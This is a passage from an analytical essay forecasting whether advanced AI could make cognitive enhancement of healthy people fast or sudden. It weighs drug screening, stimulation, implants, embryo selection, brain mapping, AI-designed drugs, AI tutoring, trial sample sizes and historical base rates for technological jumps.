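A trial of an enhancement has two delays, the time until the effect shows and the time until researchers know that it lasts.

| Technique | Time for one try | Time to show that the gain lasts | Could a verified gain come within months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug | Hours | Months of regular use | Yes, if it is small and wears off |
| Stimulation through the skull | One session | About six months | Yes, on the same terms |
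| Brain training | About six weeks | Six months or more | Possible, but the record is against it |
| New drug | Years | More years | Only with a very large effect and willing regulators |
| Implant already in a patient | Minutes to days | Months | Only for a handful of patients |
| New implant for healthy people | Years | More years | No |
| Embryo selection | About 10 years, to the first good test | 25 years, to adult ability | No |

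The strongest case for a timeline of months rests on the top two rows. Doctors already have well over a thousand approved drugs and know a good deal about the short-term safety of each. Testing a thousand of them on healthy adults, with 200 people per drug who each take it on one day and a placebo on another, would require 200,000 volunteers and 400,000 sessions. Five hundred centres running 20 sessions a day would finish in 40 days. About 25 useless drugs would look helpful by chance, and a second round with new volunteers and different researchers would eliminate nearly all of them. The testing itself would take about two months. Stimulation would be even easier to test, since volunteers can wear a headset at home.

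This is a serious argument, but governments could have run such a project decades ago without advanced AI. It lacks money (about $100 million at $500 a volunteer), 200,000 willing people and somebody to organise it. AI would be more useful at the next step, choosing which drugs to combine. A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to test. A system that understood the brain well enough to pick the hundred most promising pairs, with the right doses, would be doing something that people can't.

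The gain is still likely to be small, because the evolutionary argument applies in full to most of these drugs. But suppose the search found a combination that added 5 points for an afternoon, 2 more than methylphenidate. At the baseline of 0.03 points a year, those 2 points would equal about 67 years of progress in a few months, enough to count as a sudden trajectory.

Implants could in principle go further than pills, because they can reach circuits that no pill can single out. Once a device is in place, changing its settings takes seconds, but there are too many settings to try them all. An implant with 1,024 contacts can pass a current between 523,776 different pairs. Testing each pair for one minute would take about a year of round-the-clock work, and one minute is much too short to distinguish a change in memory from noise. If an AI with a good model of the brain could cut the list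 to 500 pairs, the same testing would take a little over eight hours.

Advanced AI doesn't shorten the wait for a brain implant itself, because engineers have to build it and surgeons have to show over years that it is safe enough for healthy people. Implants could conceivably enhance cognition within months only if thousands of people already had a device that could stimulate widely across the brain, so that new software could reach them overnight.

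Within months, AI could improve the polygenic scores used to select embryos, because sibling studies can test a new score on people who have already grown up. Children born from the selected embryos would still take just as long to grow up.

AI might shorten the time spent waiting for experiments, and McCarty describes ways to do so in the laboratory. The standard bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, while a salt-marsh species, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes, and switching could take a day or so off routine experiments. Amodei hopes that cell cultures and simulations will stand in for animals and make human trials more likely to succeed at the first attempt. For cognition, though, a substitute has to predict how well a person will reason, and cultured cells can't be given reasoning tests. In the knapsack experiment by Bowman and colleagues, a drug's effect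 on standard laboratory tests did not predict its effect on a harder problem, even in the same people.

### Harder ideas, thin data and slow rules

One of the philosopher David Thorstad's arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers take the easy ones first, so holding the pace steady takes ever more effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and include it in their model, which is why they need 600 times the effort rather than ten times. Their cautious scenario still provides about 16,000 times more than that. Where progress depends mainly on thinking, the growing difficulty of finding ideas increases the effort a speed-up requires but doesn't prevent it.

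Enhancement techniques themselves also have diminishing returns. The gains from better polygenic scores and extra embryos flatten out, and those from higher doses of a stimulant eventually reverse. No amount of research effort changes these patterns, so even a brilliant researcher needs a different technique to go beyond them. Amodei makes a similar point in a footnote, where he says that AI that builds better AI will matter less for science than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit the pace of progress. He also thinks AI will find ways around more and more of these factors over time. Both could be true, with the limits mattering more in the early years.

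A related worry is that there is too little good data about the brain for a clever AI to work with. McCarty points out that when scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns, while the rest survived and looked entirely normal. If deleting one gene can have such different results, reasoning alone cannot show what 100 edits would do to a human brain. He also repeats a story from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling the reaction. To find the problem, a robot would have had to notice the oily film on the dish.

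An AI working on brain implants would soon run out of data, because so few people have them and almost none of those people are healthy. Brain stimulation at home could supply far more. The algorithm from Cohen Kadosh's group needed 290 sessions to learn how to set one number, the strength of the current. With 290,000 sessions, an AI could learn how frequency, position and timing work together, if enough volunteers could be found. If data are the bottleneck, the first gains will come from the techniques whose data are easiest to collect, which are also the ones with the smallest effects so far.

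The rules around human experiments are harder to get past. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. On the same problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if technology moves ten times faster and people don't, it is as if technology had kept its old pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

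Enhancement drugs are also harder to get approved than treatments, because regulators weigh a drug's risks against the disease it treats, and a healthy person has no disease. A side effect that is tolerable in a schizophrenia drug would prevent approval of a pill for office workers. Advanced AI also would not remove the American ban on trials of edited embryos.

Much enhancement falls outside the rules. Doctors prescribe drugs approved for other purposes, and companies sell embryo rankings without having run a trial. Loose rules speed up use without producing verified gains. Selling products sooner could also slow the gathering of evidence, since someone who can buy a product has less reason to join a trial and risk getting the placebo.

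### If AI makes enhancement less useful

Amodei forecasts that scientific progress will speed up once AI is better than the best human scientists. By then, a few extra IQ points would be worth less in the job market, at least for work that a computer can do. Companies might reasonably decide that data centres are a better investment than cognitive enhancement. If so, enhancement would stay slow because few people were working on it, even though AI had made it much easier.

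It isn't clear that advanced AI would end interest in cognitive enhancement. Some people would want to be cleverer for its own sake, or to understand what the machines were doing, and Musk argues that humanity will need implants to keep up. Research might also become so cheap that a little interest would be enough. If a thousand out of a million AI copies worked on enhancement at 10 to 100 times human speed, they would probably do more thinking than the field has had in its whole history. They would still need human volunteers, and that part of the research wouldn't get cheaper.

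The objection applies more strongly to one reason for wanting enhancement, the hope that smarter people could guide the arrival of advanced AI. Any enhancement that needs advanced AI to invent it must come after it, and choosing an embryo today would produce an enhanced adult only about 25 years from now. Only methods that work on adults, and that researchers could develop without advanced AI, could come in time.

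### Researchers who enhance themselves

If enhancement made researchers smarter, they might invent better enhancements, which would make the next researchers smarter still, and progress would keep speeding up.

A simple model shows how strong the loop would have to be. Suppose each IQ point makes researchers 2% more productive (an assumption, since nobody has measured it for gains from enhancement), and that every researcher takes up each gain at once. Then

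pace of enhancement = starting pace × (1 + 0.02 × points gained so far)

If each point researchers gain adds 2% to the pace of progress, the pace doubles once they have gained 50 points. At a starting pace of 0.03 points a year, doubling takes about 1,150 years, or about 230 if each point adds 10%. At 2% a point, it takes about 115 years from a starting pace of 0.3 points a year, and less than 12 from 3 points a year. This feedback loop can therefore amplify progress that is already fast, but it does little to speed up a slow field.

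Enhanced scientists could develop better enhancements, but training time would slow this feedback loop for some techniques. A drug or an implant would work on people who are already scientists, so training would add no delay. Selected embryos would first have to grow up and go through school. A child born in 2027 who finishes a doctorate at 28 would begin independent research in 2055. A very bright child might finish at 22 and begin in 2049. With embryo selection, the loop would therefore repeat only three or four times in a century.

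A better version of the argument relies on a few exceptional people rather than the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields, outstanding researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If a technique could turn good scientists into outstanding ones, the estimate of 2% a point would be far too low for them, and a few hundred such people might matter more than a small gain for everyone. Drugs, training and stimulation have produced nothing close to an effect of that size. Repeated embryo selection might, but its benefits would take the longest to arrive.

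AI systems that do research have their own feedback loop, without these delays. Engineers can make as many copies of a trained AI as their computers can run, and the copies need no training of their own. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year. If each IQ point adds 2% of a human researcher's current productivity, researchers would have to gain 200 points to become five times as productive. Enhanced scientists could therefore set the pace only if AI research stalled, or governments held it back, for several decades.

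## What AI has sped up so far

Today's AI does only parts of a biologist's job, but researchers have measured how much time it saves on some of them. It saves the most time on work with images, DNA sequences and code. Steps that need living people take about as long as before.

### Brain maps

A connectome, or wiring diagram of a brain, maps every neuron and its connections. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and follow every neuron from slice to slice. The first complete connectome, for a worm with about 300 neurons, took 15 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes how biologists traced the cells with coloured pens on printed images because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory.

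Software now does most of the work of tracing neurons. One of Google's programs starts from a single pixel and adds every other pixel that belongs to the same cell. Such programs make mistakes, breaking one neuron into fragments or fusing two into one, and people have to find and fix them, a step researchers call proofreading. Proofreading a map of half a female fly's brain, finished in 2020 with 25,000 neurons, took two years and hundreds of thousands of hours, according to Popular Science's *Check out the most complete 3D brain map ever made*. At 2,000 hours a year, that is at least a hundred person-years.

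The largest map so far covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It came out in September 2026 after a decade of work. Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google acknowledge in *A connectomics milestone* that mapping a fly still takes years of human checking.

Several groups have used AI to reduce the manual proofreading of brain maps. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on human corrections to the male fly map. They estimate that it would give 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person about four years, but this raised the share of connections on the map by only 1.3 percentage points. Another method, *Probe-EM* (July 2026), cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%.

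The most ambitious estimate is for Google's PATHFINDER system, which joins neuron fragments and rates how plausible the resulting shapes are. Its developers tested it on a sample of mouse cortex and estimated that people could proofread up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. Google Research has since added artificial neurons to the training data, which reduced errors by a further 4.4%. That would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain, leaving about 3,400 if proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors.

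A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, more than 400 times as many as the fly map. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a rival method and so has a reason to stress the cost of the existing one, adapted an estimate from a Wellcome Trust report. It allows five years for imaging, two for aligning and tracing the images, and 7 to 15 for proofreading at $2 billion a year. (E11's total for proofreading, $7 to 21 billion, doesn't match its own yearly figure, which gives $14 to 30 billion.)

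Done one after another, those steps would take 14 to 22 years. If proofreading really went 84 times faster with the same number of people, it would take one or two months, and the project would take a little over seven years. The whole project would be only two to three times faster because the microscopes would then limit the pace. For now, Google and its partners are working on one portion of the mouse brain.

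A finished map would also not be enough to simulate a brain. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still can't simulate all of its behaviour. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces its zigzag movement towards a chemical, but little else.

### Models of brain activity

Some researchers train AI to forecast brain activity from recordings, without using a map of the brain's wiring. One group pooled recordings from 284 worms, trained neural networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. The forecasts stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Doubling the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From this, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a two-minute forecast would need data from about 8,400 worms.

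Worms are cheap to breed in large numbers. Larger brains are harder to model. Models that forecast activity in larval zebrafish beat simple baselines, but Google Research finds that they leave room for improvement.

Researchers have built a "digital twin" of part of the mouse brain, a model they can experiment on in a computer. Princeton University (2025) describes how scientists use one to develop hypotheses and then test them in the laboratory. The twin draws on the same project that mapped half a billion connections in a mouse's visual cortex. This probably saves time, since researchers can test a simulated cortex on thousands of images, compared with a few hundred for a real mouse.

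None of these models has led to an intervention that improves anyone's cognition. One reason is that forecasting the activity of an untreated brain is a different problem from forecasting how it will respond to treatment. The worm forecasts leave out what the animal senses and how it behaves. To choose a drug or an electrical current, researchers would need to know how it changes brain activity and how that change affects test performance.

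Much simpler models have been used in people. Statistical models control when memory implants stimulate the brain, an algorithm sets the currents for stimulation through the skull, and neural networks decode attempted speech. These models work from test scores or signals from a limited number of electrodes, and none of them needed a wiring diagram of the brain.

### Drugs

Insilico Medicine, a drug company that uses generative AI, has taken the drug rentosertib into the last stage of human trials. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used one program to identify the protein TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis, and another to design a molecule that blocks it.

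Researchers measured how much air each of the mid-stage trial's 71 patients could breathe out after a deep breath. Over 12 weeks, this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports. The patients were split among four groups, so the comparison is between two groups of about 18 people each. Iclepertin also looked promising at this stage, in a trial with seven times as many patients, but later failed.

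The final trial is to enrol 320 patients, who will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient took a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

| Step | Dates | Length |
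|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | Mid-2019 to February 2021 | About 18 months |
| Animal safety tests, first human trials, mid-stage trial | February 2021 to June 2025, when results came out | Over 4 years |
| Gap before the first dose of the final trial | June 2025 to September 2026 | 15 months |
| Final trial and approval | 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

AI shortened the stage in the first row. *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that it took 18 months. The same work takes five years on the 12-year path assumed earlier for a brain drug, so AI may have saved about three and a half years. The whole path would still take 10 or 11 years, but it might have taken about 14 without AI, so the total speed-up is roughly 1.3 times.

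The trials themselves did not get shorter. The main measure in the final trial is how quickly patients lose lung capacity over a year, so each patient has to take part for a year. Enrolment may go quickly because 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics are recruiting, but that depends on money and organisation.

Other drugs have got further if "AI-designed" includes those found with older kinds of computing. Nimbus Therapeutics found the psoriasis pill zasocitinib with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning. Takeda, which now owns the pill, announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in its final trials.

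The schizophrenia drug ulotaront, the example closest to cognition, is less encouraging. Sunovion and PsychoGenics found it by using machine learning to classify how mice behaved on different compounds. Both of its main phase 3 trials failed in 2023, with unusually large improvements among patients on placebo. Machine learning had helped the companies find a new kind of molecule, but it couldn't make patients' symptoms easier to measure. Enhancement trials have a similar problem, because practice and expectation can raise participants' scores.

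### Laboratory work

Most AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check the answer quickly, such as mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Answers in biology are slower and more expensive to check, but some of the field's computing has become much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* reported that the company's AI, Claude, had taken under four weeks to rewrite more than 30 programs for predicting and designing molecules, making them about four times faster on average. Someone still has to make the molecules, and Anthropic also announced a design competition that includes laboratory tests of over 5,000 proteins.

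AI can also choose which experiments robots run. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had picked more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for an automated laboratory to test over six rounds. The work cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. This kind of experiment suits AI well because robots can test thousands of mixtures at once and each result is a number, neither of which is true of memory experiments on people.

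Anthropic's best-known biology result is a family of enzymes it announced later in September. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used Claude to search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. This would take an expert weeks or even months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed an arrangement that resembles CRISPR in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with a string of short repeats next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein.

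The discovery may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had studied them for four years without publishing. He had used Claude for much of that time and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on his work but can't be sure, Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says it knew of no published work on the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that many people in the field already knew about these enzymes.

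Whoever is right about the training data, AI made finding candidates perhaps 30 times faster, if the alternative was a month, but it did not speed up understanding them. By Mestre's account, he had the enzymes in 2022 and was still working out what he had found four years later, though he had AI to help with code and drafts for three of those years. Anthropic's search took 21 hours, but nobody knows what the system does, and human scientists ran every laboratory experiment. Outside reviewers had not yet checked the results when Anthropic announced them.

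AI may help less with experiments done by hand. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried standard biology procedures, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only ordinary internet resources. The groups did not differ significantly on the trial's main measure. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. Newer models might do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them. Much laboratory skill is in the hands and eyes, which fits McCarty's story of the leaking rubber gasket.

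### Fast approval and slow output

Regulators and manufacturers can move much faster than usual. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with a mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, which is toxic to the brain. About half of infants with the severe form of his condition die. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed a gene editor to correct his mutation, tested it in mice and monkeys, and had it manufactured. The FDA allowed the treatment within a week of receiving the application, and he received the first dose in February 2025, about six months after his diagnosis.

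An enhancement might not go as quickly as KJ's treatment did. KJ had a deadly disease and few alternatives. Doctors knew which letter of his DNA was wrong, and the fatty particles that carried the editor naturally collect in the liver. A trial on one patient also can't show how often side effects occur. Still, governments could speed up approval, which is assumed to take a year on the path to a new brain drug. Cutting that to a week would shorten the AI-assisted path from 7.5 years to 6.5.

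Software has the opposite problem, because AI speeds up only a small part of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan describes the research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

By Amdahl's law, if coding went 2.8 times faster and releases came out 1.3 times faster, coding took up only about 36% of the time needed to release a program. The rest is presumably deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Unlike software, brain research needs volunteers, animals and regulatory approval, so it will probably show a wider gap between effort and output. Downloads are the closest measure here to a verified gain, and they didn't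 rise to match.

### Thinking with AI, and without it afterwards

AI also helps people directly with mental work. *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability* (Turner, 2026) cites an experiment in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks with AI assistance, and another with 6,000 workers in which some users spent 25% less time on email. These gains come from using AI as a tool, and the evidence on how it affects unaided ability is mixed.

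In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor on 194 Harvard physics students. Each student learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in a well-run class with group exercises. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Students took the tests right after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

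A larger experiment tested what happens when students lose access. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice:

- Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it.
- Students with a tutor that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers did 127% better on the practice problems, and about as well as the control group on the exam.

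Students with the ordinary chatbot had often asked it for the answer. The tutor prevented the harm, but its 127% advantage in practice vanished in the exam. The practice sessions alone would have suggested a very large enhancement.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so busier clinics or different patients could explain some of the fall.

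Turner also cites research at MIT in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed less brain engagement and did worse when they later had to write without it. The study was small, with 54 people at the start and only 18 in the later session in which people swapped methods. Lower brain activity during an easier task is also not evidence of damage, since a person using a calculator would presumably show it too.

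These studies suggest that people's skills improve with practice and decline when they leave the work to a tool. One explanation for falling scores on Norway's army test is that people practise arithmetic less because they use calculators, and AI can take over much more than arithmetic. A population that used AI heavily could become more productive while its average unaided test scores fell.

Tutoring is the most likely way for AI to raise unaided ability, because schooling is the one intervention known to add points to healthy children's scores. If an AI tutor really taught twice as much in the same time, students might gain some of the points that come with a year of school sooner. Nobody has shown this, because the tutoring studies tested students only on the material taught and did not measure transfer to other skills.

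### Has AI found an enhancement?

As of late 2026, AI has not led to the discovery of any verified enhancement for healthy people. The algorithm that chose stimulation currents came closest, but it did not help its volunteers as a group. Companies have improved the polygenic scores used to rank embryos, mainly with larger data sets and better statistics. The best-known AI-designed drugs treat lung and skin diseases.

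This absence is not strong evidence that AI won't help with new drugs. If rentosertib reaches the market, it will have taken a decade, so an enhancement drug that AI had designed in 2023 would still be years from its final trial. The lack of results is stronger evidence where tests are quick. A good AI-chosen combination of existing drugs, or a better stimulation pattern, could have gone from idea to replicated result within a year or two. Hardly anyone seems to have tried either, and it isn't clear whether the reason is poor ideas or a lack of funding for volunteers.

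## What evidence would tell a slow path from a sudden one

AI has produced no verified enhancement so far, which is consistent with all three trajectories. They diverge later, and how soon anyone could tell them apart depends mostly on the size of the gains. A trial with a few dozen people would detect a drug that added 15 points, but a trial with hundreds could miss one that added a single point.

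### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers give a new pill to one group and a placebo to another, then compare the groups' average IQ scores. People's scores vary so much that the averages would differ a little even if the pill did nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm from a useless pill, the researchers need about

people per group = 15.7 × (15 ÷ gain in points)²

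The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and the 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 accounts for the noise from both groups, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the margins, in standard errors, required for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many people.

| True gain | Years of progress at 0.03 points a year | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 5 | 157,000 |
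| 0.6 points | 20 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 33 | 3,500 |
| 1.5 points | 50 | 1,570 |
| 5 points | 167 | 141 |
| 15 points | 500 | 16 |

Even a sudden trajectory could be hard to detect. If it added only 0.6 points, a trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to find the gain. Small trials can detect only large gains, however quickly they came. The slow trajectory would add 0.15 points in five years, and no one will recruit the 157,000 people per group needed to detect that. Until at least 2031, slow progress will therefore look the same as no progress.

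Small trials can also make a tiny gain look large. With 30 people per group, researchers can reliably detect only gains of about 11 IQ points or more. Smaller gains sometimes reach statistical significance by luck, but only if the measured difference is nearly 8 points or more. If a treatment really adds 1 point, about one such trial in 25 will show a gain that large, and most of the others will show no significant effect. The dual n-back result of 2008, equivalent to about 8 IQ points, came from experiments with even smaller groups.

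Researchers need fewer people if they test everyone beforehand and adjust for those scores. If scores before and after treatment correlate at 0.8, the required number falls by 64%, so 51 people per group would be enough to detect a gain of 5 points. Repeating a trial protects against chance results better than enlarging it does. A useless treatment has a 1 in 40 chance of producing a significant gain in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two independent trials.

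### How often technology has jumped

Whether to expect a sudden gain depends partly on how often other technologies have leapt ahead of their trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases to judge whether AI itself might advance in a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures each jump in years of earlier progress:

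1. Choose a measure, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and collect its values over time.
2. Work out how fast it was improving before each new value.
3. Convert the new advance into years of progress at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed.
4. Judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value really falls outside it. If so, the jump is "robust".

In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

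AI Impacts checked 38 trends and found 88 jumps that were at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Of these, 39 were at least a century ahead, and 14 of those were robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the large, robust jumps to ten events, because some events produced jumps on several measures at once. It also lists five events with clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 less certain events. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not produce a jump of even ten years, though the group had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

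When this method is applied to enhancement drugs, the answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the last record is methylphenidate's rough 3 points in 1954 and the earlier rate was 0.03 points a year, a drug that added 5 points in 2028 would beat the record by 2 points, or 67 years of progress. That would not be a jump, because 74 years would have passed. A drug that added 8 points would be a jump of about 93 years. Under the compression factor, even the 2-point gain would count as sudden if AI found it in a few months, because that measure ignores the decades without progress. Both measures are reasonable, but the compression factor is better for judging whether AI made the difference.

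Large jumps also appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the height of a building, but in none of the 6 that came closer to tracking what the product was for, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The number of electrodes on an implant is a feature, while a gain on unpractised tests is closer to the purpose of enhancement. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern is a reason to expect jumps in electrode counts before jumps in IQ.

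Penicillin is the closest comparison to an enhancement drug. It cured syphilis, but it put the decline in US deaths from the disease no more than ten years ahead of the existing trend. A new enhancer could likewise raise the best achievable performance without a visible effect on the population as a whole.

History offers more support for a sudden path, because several trends sped up about tenfold after a breakthrough. The record temperature for superconductivity rose 0.41 degrees a year before a new compound appeared in 1987 and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards, 14 times as fast. Airspeed records rose about 8 times as fast after a British jet's flight in 1956 as they had before it.

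### What base rate this gives

AI Impacts warns that it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rates of jumps it reports are roughly an upper limit for technology in general. It also expects many minor errors in its data. The number of jumps also depends on the curve used to model past progress. Royal Navy warship tonnage has 11 jumps if progress is linear or exponential, but a faster-than-exponential curve fits the same data with no jump of more than ten years of progress.

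*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. It classifies 19 as having had a jump and 13 as possibly having had one. It rates 12 of the jumps as big and includes a guess that a closer look would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which is 8% of the list. The classification was quick and subjective, based mostly on encyclopedia entries.

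He also estimated that a technology that has a big jump at some point has about a 1% chance of having it in any given year. Only about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump, so the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts also reports about 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecaster's figure depends on his guess of one third and the AI Impacts figure comes from hand-picked trends.

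At 0.1% a year, the chance of a century-sized jump in cognitive enhancement in the next five years would be 0.5%. The sudden trajectory requires only decades of progress, so its chance is somewhat higher. For AI itself, the forecaster raised his estimates to 30% and 2% a year, which multiply to 0.6% a year. He did this by feel, and noted that the historical odds may apply only while humans do the research. That possibility is the main reason to go above the base rate for enhancement, since the question is what happens when AI does the research.

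Some people reject the exercise altogether. One commenter on the forecaster's post argues that almost anything looks continuous on some graph afterwards, and suggests asking instead whether a change caught other large groups off guard. The growth of European ships, for example, may have been smooth for Europeans but sudden for the Aztecs. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, another commenter says that predictions from past technologies rest on shaky analogies and cherry-picked cases. The Wikipedia list addresses the cherry-picking reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that brain enhancement will progress like bridges or other past technologies, so 0.5% is best treated as a starting point.

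### Early signs for each technique

Verified gains come at the end of a long chain of work, so other things should change first. The table gives one sign for each technique. Its predictions for the ends of 2028 and 2031 are rough judgements, except for the accelerated figures in the first row, which add 0.3 points a year to today's value. The sudden column assumes a jump large enough to notice.

| Early sign | Late 2026 | Slow | Accelerated | Sudden |
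|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs: best replicated gain in healthy adults | About 3 points for a few hours | 2028: 3; 2031: 3 | 2028: 3.6; 2031: 4.5 | 2028: 8 or more |
| New brain drugs: years from target to first human dose | About 6 (assumed) | 2028: 6; 2031: 5 | 2028: 4; 2031: 2.5 | 2028: under 2; 2031: under 1 |
| Stimulation through the skull: average gain over sham on unpractised tests | None shown | None | 2028: none; 2031: 1 to 2 points | 2028: 5 points or more |
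| Training and AI tutoring: gain on unpractised tests over an active control group | None for training; unmeasured for tutoring | None | 2028: none; 2031: 1 to 2 points | 2028: 5 points or more |
| Implants: healthy people who have one for enhancement | None in company trials | None | 2028: none; 2031: a handful | 2028: a handful; 2031: hundreds |
| Polygenic scores: R² among siblings, corrected for test error | About 0.2, by company figures | 2028: 0.22; 2031: 0.25 | 2028: 0.25; 2031: 0.35 | 2028: 0.4; 2031: 0.5 |
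| Eggs made from stem cells | No known human birth | No human embryos | 2031: human embryos in the laboratory | 2028: human embryos; 2031: first births |

Techniques that are quick to test are the most useful to watch over the next two years. If no strong combination of existing drugs has appeared by 2028, that would count against the sudden trajectory. A lack of healthy people with implants by then would be weak evidence, because they are expected in only one of the three trajectories.

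For drugs and stimulation, trial size would be an even earlier sign. Bowman's drug experiment had 40 volunteers and Cohen Kadosh's test of personalised stimulation had 37. Someone who expected an AI-chosen combination to add 5 points would register a trial with several hundred healthy people and say in advance which tests would count. Trial registries are public, so outsiders would see this months before any result.

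The accelerated figure of 2.5 years for new drugs comes from the path assumed earlier for a brain drug. That path includes six years of work before human trials, which would shrink to 2.4 years if AI did four of those years' work ten times faster. Getting below one year would mean replacing most animal experiments, so it would be good evidence that AI was reducing the time spent waiting as well as the time spent thinking.

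Animal experiments could also give early warning. The Sociable's *Dystopian Mind-Reading, Brain Control Tech Is Not Imminent* (2026) reports that at a summit in February 2026, the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli described using AI and lasers to write patterns of activity into a mouse's brain and make the mouse see something that wasn't there. His team uses a digital twin of the brain to design these patterns, not just to predict what an untreated brain will do. The next sign to look for is a mouse that learns or remembers better because of such a pattern. Doing the same in people would be much harder, because the method controls neurons with light.

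Rising investment is weak evidence of faster progress, since venture funding for neurotechnology has grown for a decade without producing a verified cognitive gain in healthy people. The Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the future* reports that Merge Labs was expected to be valued at $850 million and that Nudge, which is developing a focused-ultrasound brain interface, raised $100 million.

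### RAND Europe's signals for brain interfaces

Policymakers need to spot a working enhancement implant early enough to regulate it. To help them, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, looked for the technical features that could make augmentation possible and the signals that could reveal it. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) draws on a literature review, interviews with technical and legal experts, and a workshop that tested a way of separating augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation.

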